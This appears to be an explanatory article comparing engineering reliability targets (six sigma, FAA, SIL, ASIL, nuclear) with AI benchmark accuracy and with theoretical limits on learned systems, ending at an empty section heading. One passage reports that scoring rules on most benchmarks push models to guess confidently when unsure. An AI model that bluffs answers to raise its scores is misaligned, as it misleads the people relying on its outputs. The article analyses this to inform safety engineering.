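# Whether AI systems can reach six-sigma reliability, and why benchmark accuracy rarely predicts error rates in use

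## Reliability targets in engineering and the meaning of six sigma

Six sigma is a quality standard from manufacturing that, by convention, allows at most 3.4 defects for every million chances to produce one. Engineers who design aircraft, reactors, cars and industrial controls work to similar failure targets, some looser than six sigma and some stricter by several orders of magnitude. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly report benchmark accuracy instead, which is the percentage of a fixed set of questions with known answers that a system gets right. Good systems usually score between 90 and 99.9 percent.

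Even at the top of that range, the system gets one answer in a thousand wrong, about 300 times the six-sigma allowance. The gap tends to be wider in use, because many systems make more errors there than in testing. The size of the gap, and whether anyone can close it, depend partly on what the engineering figures measure.

### The normal curve and the 1.5-sigma drift

Bill Smith, an engineer at Motorola, introduced Six Sigma in 1986 as a set of techniques for reducing defects. The name refers to the standard deviation, written σ or "sigma", which measures how widely values scatter around their mean. Suppose a machine cuts rods to a length of 100 millimetres and the customer accepts any rod within a fixed tolerance on either side. If the lengths follow the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that arises when many small independent disturbances add up, about 68 percent of them lie within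 one sigma of the mean and 99.7 percent within three. Engineers call the process six sigma when six standard deviations fit between the mean and the nearer limit of the tolerance.

An undisturbed six-sigma process would then produce about 2 defective rods per billion, one too long and one too short. The official figure of 3.4 defects per million is roughly 1,700 times higher.

The difference is an allowance for drift. Processes usually perform worse over the long run than they did in the short study that measured them, because the mean moves, or the scatter grows, or both. The convention assumes that the mean slides 1.5 sigma towards one of the limits. That limit is then only 4.5 sigma away, and the defect rate follows from the tail of the curve beyond it:

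defects per million = 1,000,000 × (1 − Φ(6 − 1.5)) ≈ 3.4

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The opposite limit is now 7.5 sigma away and contributes almost nothing, so the figure includes only one tail.

The 1.5-sigma allowance has little evidence behind it. Mikel Harry, who proposed it, derived it from tolerances in the height of a stack of discs and claimed that all processes shift by that much every 50 samples. This is hard to believe as a general law. But the convention does adjust the headline number for worse performance in use than in the trial. Developers of AI systems normally publish the accuracy measured in the test, with no such allowance.

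The same arithmetic is relevant to any system whose errors are very rare, because the fewer defects a process has in its trial, the more a given disturbance multiplies them. A process with three standard deviations between its mean and the limits produces about 2,700 defects per million while centred and about 66,800 after the 1.5-sigma drift, a 25-fold rise. The same drift increases the six-sigma process's defects 1,700-fold.

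The bell curve mostly doesn't apply to an AI system that sorts items or answers questions, because a label is right or wrong, with no length to measure against a tolerance. For such a system, "six sigma" is shorthand for an error rate of 3.4 per million attempts in actual use.

A sigma level depends on what counts as an attempt. Manufacturers measure defects per million *opportunities*, and one product can contain many opportunities. If a circuit board has 1,000 solder joints and each joint has a 3.4 in a million chance of being bad, about one board in 300 has a bad joint. The process is therefore at six sigma per joint but about 4.2 sigma per board. A program that writes text likewise has different error rates per word, per claim and per document, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

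Engineers who run computer services tend to measure reliability in nines instead. Three nines means 99.9 percent success, and five nines means 99.999 percent. Each additional nine cuts errors by a factor of ten. The conversion below uses the formula above and includes the drift.

| Success rate | Nines | Errors per million | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | between one and two | 50,000 | 3.1 |
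| 99% | two | 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | three | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | four | 100 | 5.2 |
| 99.999% | five | 10 | 5.8 |
| 99.99966% | about five and a half | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 99.9999% | six | 1 | 6.3 |

### Targets for aircraft, plants, cars and reactors

The most frequently quoted figure in this debate, one in a billion, comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft, gives the figure and its history. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which, where a manufacturer uses numbers to show it, means a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limits are higher for less severe conditions, at 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, in which a small number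 of people might die, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, in which the crew's workload rises significantly or passengers suffer physical distress.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that perhaps a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. It concluded that all system-related causes together should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking this by adding up every hazard proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed under the whole approach, which combines numerical targets with engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service. The US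 National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Industrial plants mostly use the scale in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The National Academies give traffic lights at an intersection as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives two numerical measures for each level. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as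 an emergency shutdown that plant conditions trigger no more than once a year. They use failures per hour for a function that works continuously. For a function called on more than once a year but not continuously, the process-industry version of the standard permits either measure. The probability of failure on demand can also be expressed as a reduction in risk. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) equates SIL 2 with reducing risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and SIL 4 with a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

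Car makers follow ISO 26262, whose levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the level for the most serious risks. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), random hardware faults may cause an ASIL D function to violate its safety goal at a rate of no more than 10 "failures in time" (10 per 10⁹ hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour). A Texas Instruments technical note (2020) lists the same limit, and 100 failures in time for ASIL B and C. For nuclear reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years of operation.

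Human drivers also provide a baseline, though nobody designed it. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's early figure for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

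| Event | Rate per demand, year or mile | Rate per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition, large passenger aircraft | – | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | FAA |
| Hazardous failure condition, same aircraft | – | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | FAA |
| Failure of a SIL 4 safety function | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Lundteigen and colleagues |
| Failure of a SIL 3 safety function | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Lundteigen and colleagues |
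| Failure of a SIL 2 safety function | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Lundteigen and colleagues |
| Failure of a SIL 1 safety function | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Lundteigen and colleagues |
| Random hardware faults that violate an ASIL D safety goal in a car | – | at most 10⁻⁸ | *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* |
| Damage to a reactor core | about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | about 10⁻⁸ | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
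| Death on US roads, 2025 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ per vehicle mile | about 3 × 10⁻⁷, at an assumed 30 miles an hour | NHTSA |

The last row counts deaths from every cause, including drink, speed, weather and other people's mistakes, whereas each aircraft row covers a single failure condition. It also counts deaths rather than errors, and drivers make mistakes far more often than they kill anyone, so it is a poor measure of how often a human misreads a road sign.

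### From errors per decision to errors per hour

Even SIL 4 allows 10 to 100 failures per million demands, while six sigma allows 3.4. That comparison alone doesn't show that a six-sigma classifier is good enough for the most critical jobs in a chemical plant.

The frequency of the demands spoils the comparison. Lundteigen and colleagues give the relation for a plant with one protective function:

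hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure per demand

In one worked example, a vessel in a gas-processing plant collects gas from equipment that needs venting, and a safety function must open the outlet when the pressure reaches a set point. If that happens twice a year, the function is allowed to fail five times in a thousand, which is SIL 2. If it happens 20 times a year, the function is allowed to fail only five times in ten thousand, which is SIL 3, because the tolerated frequency of accidents is the same. The demand rate also links the per-demand and per-hour forms of the SIL scale. The upper limit for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which at one demand a year, or every 8,760 hours, comes to about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the upper limit of the per-hour band for SIL 4.

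A component that acts once a year, with 3.4 errors per million actions, would fail at a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below even the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹. But perception software acts constantly. A classifier that reads 30 camera images a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour, and at six sigma it would make about 0.37 errors an hour, or one every 2.7 hours. If every error were dangerous, the hazard rate would be more than eight orders of magnitude above the aircraft limit. To meet that limit, the classifier would need an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision, or about fourteen nines of reliability.

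Not every error is dangerous. A car that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry in one frame is no less safe for it. The share of errors that are dangerous has to be measured, but for the six-sigma classifier to stay within 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per hour, that share could be no more than about one in 370 million.

A more promising reply is that the car does not act on single frames. Suppose it takes three wrong frames in a row to cause harm. If the errors were independent, this would happen about 4 × 10⁻¹² times an hour, well below the target. However, images a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one is probably hard to recognise in the next. The true rate therefore lies somewhere between the two calculated rates, which are eleven orders of magnitude apart. Locating it requires data on how errors cluster, which even an accurate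 per-decision error rate does not provide.

### Random faults, design errors and software

The numbers in these standards mainly describe random hardware failures, which is another reason not to treat 10⁻⁹ as a test score that an AI model has to reach.

The calculation is straightforward for such hardware. In the gas-plant case, Lundteigen and colleagues assume failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the pressure sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the electronic logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve, values they call hypothetical but close to those in data handbooks. The total failure rate λ is therefore 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A part that fails silently stays broken until the next inspection, on average for half the interval τ between inspections, so the probability that the function is unavailable when needed is about λτ/2. With an inspection every 2,439 hours, this gives 0.005, the SIL 2 requirement from above. Inspecting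 ten times as often reduces the probability tenfold, though it also causes some wear, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out.

This has no equivalent in a trained classifier, which is not broken when it misreads an image. It has no worn part to replace, and inspecting it does not change how it reads that image.

Engineers call faults of this second kind systematic. People introduce them during specification, design or programming, and they appear whenever the right conditions occur. Conventional software has only systematic faults, and regulators mostly do not ask for its failure rate. The FAA observes that testing a complex system exhaustively can be impossible, because nobody can determine all of its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned process of reviews, checks and records meant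 to find errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this process has to be. The approach for cars is similar. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software methods in the relevant part of ISO 26262, with the required rigour tied to the ASIL.

Comparing AI error rates with 10⁻⁹ is to some extent a category mistake. The FAA limits its probability figures to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard and says that they are not accident-rate goals. A critic who demands laboratory proof that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours is asking for more than aviation requires of ordinary flight software.

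The exemption does little for learned systems, however, because ordinary code qualifies for it through a specification. Engineers write down what the program must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. No one can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so developers have the system learn from examples instead. The National Academies note that, for this reason, the established safeguards against systematic faults are generally a poor match for machine learning. A companion standard to ISO 26262, on the "safety of the intended functionality", does cover harm from a system that has no faults in the ordinary sense but still performs inadequately, including harm caused by the limits of learned algorithms.

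Some people go further and hold that systematic faults have no meaningful probability at all, as the engineering-software supplier itemis does in its glossary. This seems too strong. A program's response to a given input may be fixed, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and mixture, so the share it handles wrongly over a year of use is still a meaningful number. That number depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program itself.

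Even a proven error rate of 10⁻⁹ would not be enough by itself in an aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is, and several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The target therefore applies to a whole function, including its backups and crew procedures, and an AI model would be one part of that function.

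### Training, test sets and the conditions of use

A learned system's error rate depends on the inputs it receives, and the vocabulary of machine learning largely serves to identify those inputs.

Developers usually collect examples with the right answer attached, such as images labeled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, which can run to millions or billions in a large model, to reduce its errors on these examples. A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some examples back as a test set and measure accuracy on those. A benchmark is a test set, or a set of test tasks, that many groups share to compare their models. The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by their main object. According to the National Academies, an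 error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet counts as excellent. They compare this with the 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems.

Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs a system receives in use, with the frequency of each, its operational profile. Test accuracy predicts the error rate in use only to the extent that the test set resembles this profile. Any difference between the inputs in use and either the test set or the training data is called distribution shift.

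A change in the mix of inputs can change the error rate. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1 percent of images taken in daylight and 2 percent of those taken in rain at night. On a test set with 5 percent rainy night images, its error rate is 0.195 percent. In cars that encounter those conditions 20 percent of the time, the rate rises to 0.48 percent, about two and a half times as high, even though the model is the same and the test was conducted fairly.

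Traditional engineering guards against this in ways that are hard to replicate in machine learning. Under FAA guidance, equipment should operate in conditions no more severe than those in which it was qualified. If an aircraft is designed to land in low visibility, the analysis should usually treat low visibility as certain rather than reduce the estimated risk because fog is rare. If a failure can happen only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer should meet the target in that phase rather than average the risk over the whole flight. An accuracy score, by contrast, averages easy and hard inputs together.

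The meaning of "no more severe" is also unclear for images. An engineer can rank vibration or temperature on a scale and test at the far end. The National Academies point out that every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels, which makes it hard even to define which inputs a training set covers. They add that many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. Current models also cannot reliably detect whether a new input is of a kind they were trained on.

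A six-sigma target leaves very little room for errors on rare inputs that testing misses. Suppose that one input in a thousand is of a kind absent from both the training data and the test set, and that the model gets half of these wrong. That adds 500 errors per million, nearly 150 times the entire six-sigma allowance of 3.4, and the test would not detect them. To stay within the allowance, such inputs would have to make up fewer than seven in every million, even if the model made no other errors. Most real operational profiles have a long tail of many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of use.

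## Theoretical limits on the accuracy of learned systems

Several mathematical arguments, which vary widely in strength, seem to show that a learned system must always make some mistakes. Some rule out only perfect accuracy across every conceivable input, which no engineering standard requires. Others quantify the errors, so engineers can compare them with the six-sigma allowance on a particular operational profile.

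### Irreducible error

When an input does not fully determine the answer, even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians call this irreducible error, or Bayes error. Suppose a camera image shows a badly blurred shape at the roadside, and 60 percent of the shapes that look exactly like it are children and 40 percent are bins. The best possible answer is "child", and it is wrong 40 percent of the time. More training won't help, because the image does not show which it is.

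Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, measure a neural network's error on the operational profile, which gives the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. They split it into three parts:

error = estimation error + approximation error + irreducible error

Estimation error is the gap in error between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, and better training reduces it. Approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible predictor, and a better architecture reduces it. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, so neither change reduces it.

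On a yes-or-no question, each ambiguous input adds the probability of its less likely answer to the expected number of unavoidable errors. If one image in a thousand is ambiguous enough that the less likely answer has a probability of 0.4, the irreducible error rate is 0.001 × 0.4, or 400 per million, more than a hundred times the six-sigma allowance. Staying within the allowance would require no more than about 8 such images per million. This is a barrier for tasks on which competent people looking at the same input disagree about the answer.

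Irreducible error is zero for arithmetic, where "3 + 8" has one correct answer. In other tasks, how much error is irreducible depends on the input. A radar reading or the next video frame may resolve an ambiguity in a single frame, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that better data collection can reduce this error even though training cannot. They still doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because failures are so easy to find. That doubt is fair for existing networks, but it doesn't follow from their formula, in which all three terms could be tiny.

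### Sample sizes and learning curves

Even when the input determines the correct answer, a system has to learn from a finite number of examples. In the classical theory, a learner picks one rule from a fixed family of rules. The family's complexity is given by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane, for example, can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so d is 3.

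If some rule in the family is perfect, the number of examples needed to reach error rate e is of order d/e. The division by e is intuitive: mistakes that affect a share e of inputs show up only about once in every 1/e examples, so the learner rarely gets the chance to correct them. For a fairly simple family with d = 1,000 and a six-sigma target,

examples needed ≈ 1,000 / 0.0000034 ≈ 300 million

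if one ignores constants. That is a lot of data, but developers of language models train on trillions of words. The requirement is much harsher if no rule in the family is perfect and the learner has to get within e of the best one. It then grows as d/e², which gives about 9 × 10¹³ examples.

These are worst-case figures, meaning that for *some* distribution of inputs no learner can succeed with fewer examples. Natural data usually requires fewer. Image classifiers with tens of millions of adjustable weights learned ImageNet from roughly 1.3 million training photographs, which would be far too few if d/e described their behaviour. The formula therefore doesn't rule out six sigma, and it is a poor guide to how many examples a large network would need to reach it.

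Measured learning curves are a better guide. In many tasks the error falls as a power of the number of examples n:

error ∝ n⁻ᵇ

Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on progressively larger samples of text, speech and images. Loss fell as a power of the sample size, and most of the exponents b were between 0.07 and 0.35, lower than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested. The lowest came from language modelling, where loss does not measure the share of wrong answers. The exponent was about 0.31 for the error rate of a network's first guess on ImageNet.

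Reducing an error rate from 1 percent to 3.4 per million means cutting errors by a factor of about 2,900. If the error rate is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the amount of training data, the data has to grow by a factor of about 2,900^(1/b).

| Exponent b | Growth in data needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in the d/e formula) | 2,900 times |
| 0.5 | 9 million times |
| 0.35 | 8 billion times |
| 0.3 | 4 × 10¹¹ times |

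If error falls as a power law in the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.3, a classifier that reached 1 percent error with a million labeled images would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ to reach the six-sigma rate of 3.4 errors per million. To produce that many images, everyone on Earth would have to take a photograph every second for well over a year.

Learning curves probably provide the strongest practical argument against reaching six sigma by adding data, but they are weaker evidence about learned systems in general, because each curve describes one method on one task. The National Academies report that deep learning reduced the ImageNet error rate from 26 percent to under 3 percent. The standard training set stayed about the same size over that period, and most of the improvement came from better networks.

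A change of method can also remove a whole class of errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through intermediate steps, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Still, going from a 3 percent error rate to six sigma means cutting errors by another factor of nearly 9,000, and any extrapolation that far, optimistic or pessimistic, is a guess.

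### Cases absent from training

The long tail is one plausible reason learning curves are so flat, since each batch of new examples covers only a few more of the rare kinds of input.

*Missing mass* is the probability that a new example will be of a kind absent from the training sample, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It sounds impossible to measure, since it concerns things nobody has seen. But Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

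missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of examples

This works because removing one example from the training set leaves none of its kind if and only if that kind occurred exactly once. The share of one-off examples is therefore roughly the rate at which new kinds were still turning up when collection stopped. For the missing mass to be 3.4 per million, only three or four examples in a training set of a million could be one-offs.

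The estimate also connects the long tail to the exponents above. If the k-th most common kind of input has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the missing mass shrinks as n⁻⁰·⁵. If the tail is heavier, with frequencies proportional to 1/k¹·⁴³, the missing mass shrinks only as n⁻⁰·³. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives power-law curves from a model of this sort, in which the learner only memorises.

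Real learners generalise, so they can answer correctly on inputs they were not trained on. A program that has learned addition can handle sums that were absent from its training data. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next input is one absent from the training data, is a lower limit on the error rate only when the training cases carry no information about new ones.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. These models learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and their plausible false statements are called hallucinations. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces statements of each kind about as often as they occur in natural text.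 Kalai and Vempala considered arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from general rules, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that a calibrated model hallucinates on such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data, even if that data contains no falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a judge of truth. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, they show that

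error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. A model that can't separate true statements from false ones will thus also generate false ones, unless it is badly calibrated. For arbitrary facts, this gives a bound that holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

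Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once in the training data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates, so m is 364. If s is 20 percent and N is a billion, the second and third terms of the bound are each about half a percentage point, so a calibrated model must give a false date at least about 19 percent of the time.

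A bound of 19 percent is many thousands of times the six-sigma error rate, so it rules out six sigma. But the same formula gives no useful bound near the six-sigma level. For birthdays, the 2/m term alone is about 5,500 per million, so if one-off facts made up 0.5 percent of the data, the bound would be below zero and would exclude nothing. The older theorem has a similar weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it gives no useful bound once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are.

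The calibration premise can also easily fail. Standard pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. But developers then train the model further for other purposes. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after this later stage.

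Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for models to make arithmetic errors or to invent references to articles, since article titles usually appear many times in the training data.

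So the bound applies to a system that must answer every question. Abstaining replaces wrong answers with missing ones, and whether that is acceptable depends on who or what handles those cases.

Most benchmarks discourage models from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess can only help under those rules, so a system tuned to score well learns to guess when it is unsure, a habit that a safety engineer would want to remove. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, which makes guessing worthwhile only above that confidence. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and would be about 294,000 points at six-sigma confidence.

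### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes more broadly that any language model will hallucinate. It assumes only that a language model is a computable function, meaning one that a program can compute in finite time, and that every question has exactly one correct answer. The proof uses a different method, diagonalization, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

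Suppose a table has a row for every model at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds that model's answer to that question. If the "correct" answer to question 1 is defined as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's, and so on down the diagonal, then every model in the table is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues strengthen this result by making the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 through n, so that every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

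The proof is valid, but it has little to do with reliability in use. It defines the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, and there's no reason to think that reading road signs is a task of that kind. The same argument applies to any pocket calculator or autopilot. Each is also a computable function, so one can define a task at which it fails infinitely often. Engineers still certify autopilots, because an autopilot doesn't have to perform every computable task.

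Xu and colleagues list some natural tasks that are hard for any fast program, such as printing every string of length n, which takes exponentially many steps. Those limits are real, but a developer can check whether such tasks occur in the operational profile. Xu and colleagues also concede that their theorem does not cover models that draw on outside knowledge or models that never answer unfamiliar questions, and that it offers little insight into probabilities. They still conclude that language models without external aids cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, though it may be sensible on other grounds.

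Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 19 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly fails on infinitely many questions, but it makes only 1.9 errors per million, which meets the six-sigma standard.

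Suzuki and colleagues prove that some learner can make the error rate arbitrarily low, given enough correct examples from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Their learner memorises short inputs and their answers, and the data it needs grows exponentially with input length. For inputs of up to 20 characters from a 27-symbol alphabet, their formula requires about 5 × 10³⁷ examples to reach six sigma. They show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language, and they don't recommend theirs for practical use. Their theorem answers the objection that very low error rates are impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect them from a feasible amount of data.

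*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that the reassuring result assumes the training distribution adequately represents the environment in use, whereas in an open world no finite past can guarantee correctness in an infinite future. This is true, and it is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask about anything. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply any particular error rate, and engineers normally restrict a system's operating conditions because they can't vouch for an unlimited future. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which seems to confuse an infinite number of errors with a high error rate.

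### Errors near most inputs

All of these error rates hold only if inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and a result from high-dimensional geometry explains why a very low error rate may then offer little protection.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a toy problem: telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Some networks made no errors on millions of random test points, but the researchers still found errors by searching close to ordinary points. They also proved that if a model gets even a small fixed share of a sphere wrong, most points on that sphere lie close to an error, and the typical distance to an error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

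On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where d is now the number of values that describe an input, each coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Suppose the errors fill a cap at one end of the sphere and make up 3.4 per million of its surface. The cap's edge is then 4.5 standard deviations from the equator, because 3.4 per million of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, as in the six-sigma convention. Among regions of the same area, a cap has the least of the sphere within any given distance of it, so whatever shape the error region takes, at least half of the sphere lies within about 4.5/√d of an error.

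In 500 dimensions, the distance an attacker has to cover is 0.2, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. In the roughly 150,000 dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, the distance is 0.012. Greater accuracy hardly helps. At an error rate of 1 percent, the edge of the cap is already 2.3 standard deviations from the middle, so reducing errors 2,900-fold less than doubles the distance.

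The argument assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, but natural images are not. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) estimated the effect for real image collections and found that this kind of geometry accounts for only part of the weakness of existing classifiers, so more robust ones may be possible. Even so, an error rate measured on natural inputs, however low, is not evidence about inputs chosen to cause a failure.

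### Perfect safety and performance guarantees

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to ensure that no attack ever gets past the safety mechanisms. His reason is that a single failure of a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. He considers this level of safety unachievable because, in his view, every security system eventually fails.

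Yampolskiy's claim that a system will eventually fail holds if its failure rate stays constant. At the six-sigma rate of 3.4 failures per million attempts, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 percent after about 204,000 attempts. But eventual failure is not certain if the rate falls fast enough. A system with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in its first year, and half the previous year's chance in each later year, has a total chance of no more than 2 percent over unlimited time. The claim therefore depends on whether safety measures can keep improving faster than exposure grows, an empirical question that is still disputed. It also concerns whether systems far more capable than a classifier can avoid failure entirely, a stricter standard than six sigma, which permits some failures.

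The table applies both standards, zero errors and six sigma, to each argument.

| Argument | Does it exclude zero errors on all inputs? | Does it exclude 3.4 per million on a stated operational profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | Yes, if any input leaves the answer open | Only if such inputs are common enough |
| Sample-size bounds | In the worst case, for a finite sample | No, but they can make it expensive |
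| One-off facts (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes, for a calibrated model that must answer | Yes, if one-off facts are common and the model may not abstain |
| Diagonalization (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, across all computable tasks | No |
| Power-law learning curves | No, they are measured trends | No, but more data alone is rarely an affordable route |
| Errors near most inputs | No, the argument starts from a nonzero error rate | No for natural inputs; it concerns inputs an attacker picks |

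None of the arguments in this section rules out six sigma for every learned system. Irreducible error and one-off facts can rule it out for particular tasks, and a developer can often find out in advance whether they do.

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the US think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that complex machine-learning models offer no performance guarantees, either of accuracy or of consistency (the same input giving the same output each time). He quotes the National Academies' judgment that the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 percent is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Learning curves support that judgment. Closing the gap means cutting errors by a factor of 500 million, which would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ times as much data at a learning-curve exponent of 0.5.

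Carchidi's main example is a study in which a group at Arizona State University gave models block-stacking puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard puzzles, but only 23.6 percent of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, solved all of them. The scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The difference in method is more lasting, because the planner's correctness follows from its algorithm, whereas the group had to test the models to learn how accurate they were on larger puzzles.

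The planner's guarantee covers only the puzzle as written down in symbols. Engineers need a learned system to read the camera image, and if that system misidentifies the top block, the planner will produce a flawless plan for the wrong stack. Engineers have no proof that the learned system's error rate is low and, on most tasks, no proof that a low rate is impossible, so they have to measure it.

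## How much testing a very low error rate requires

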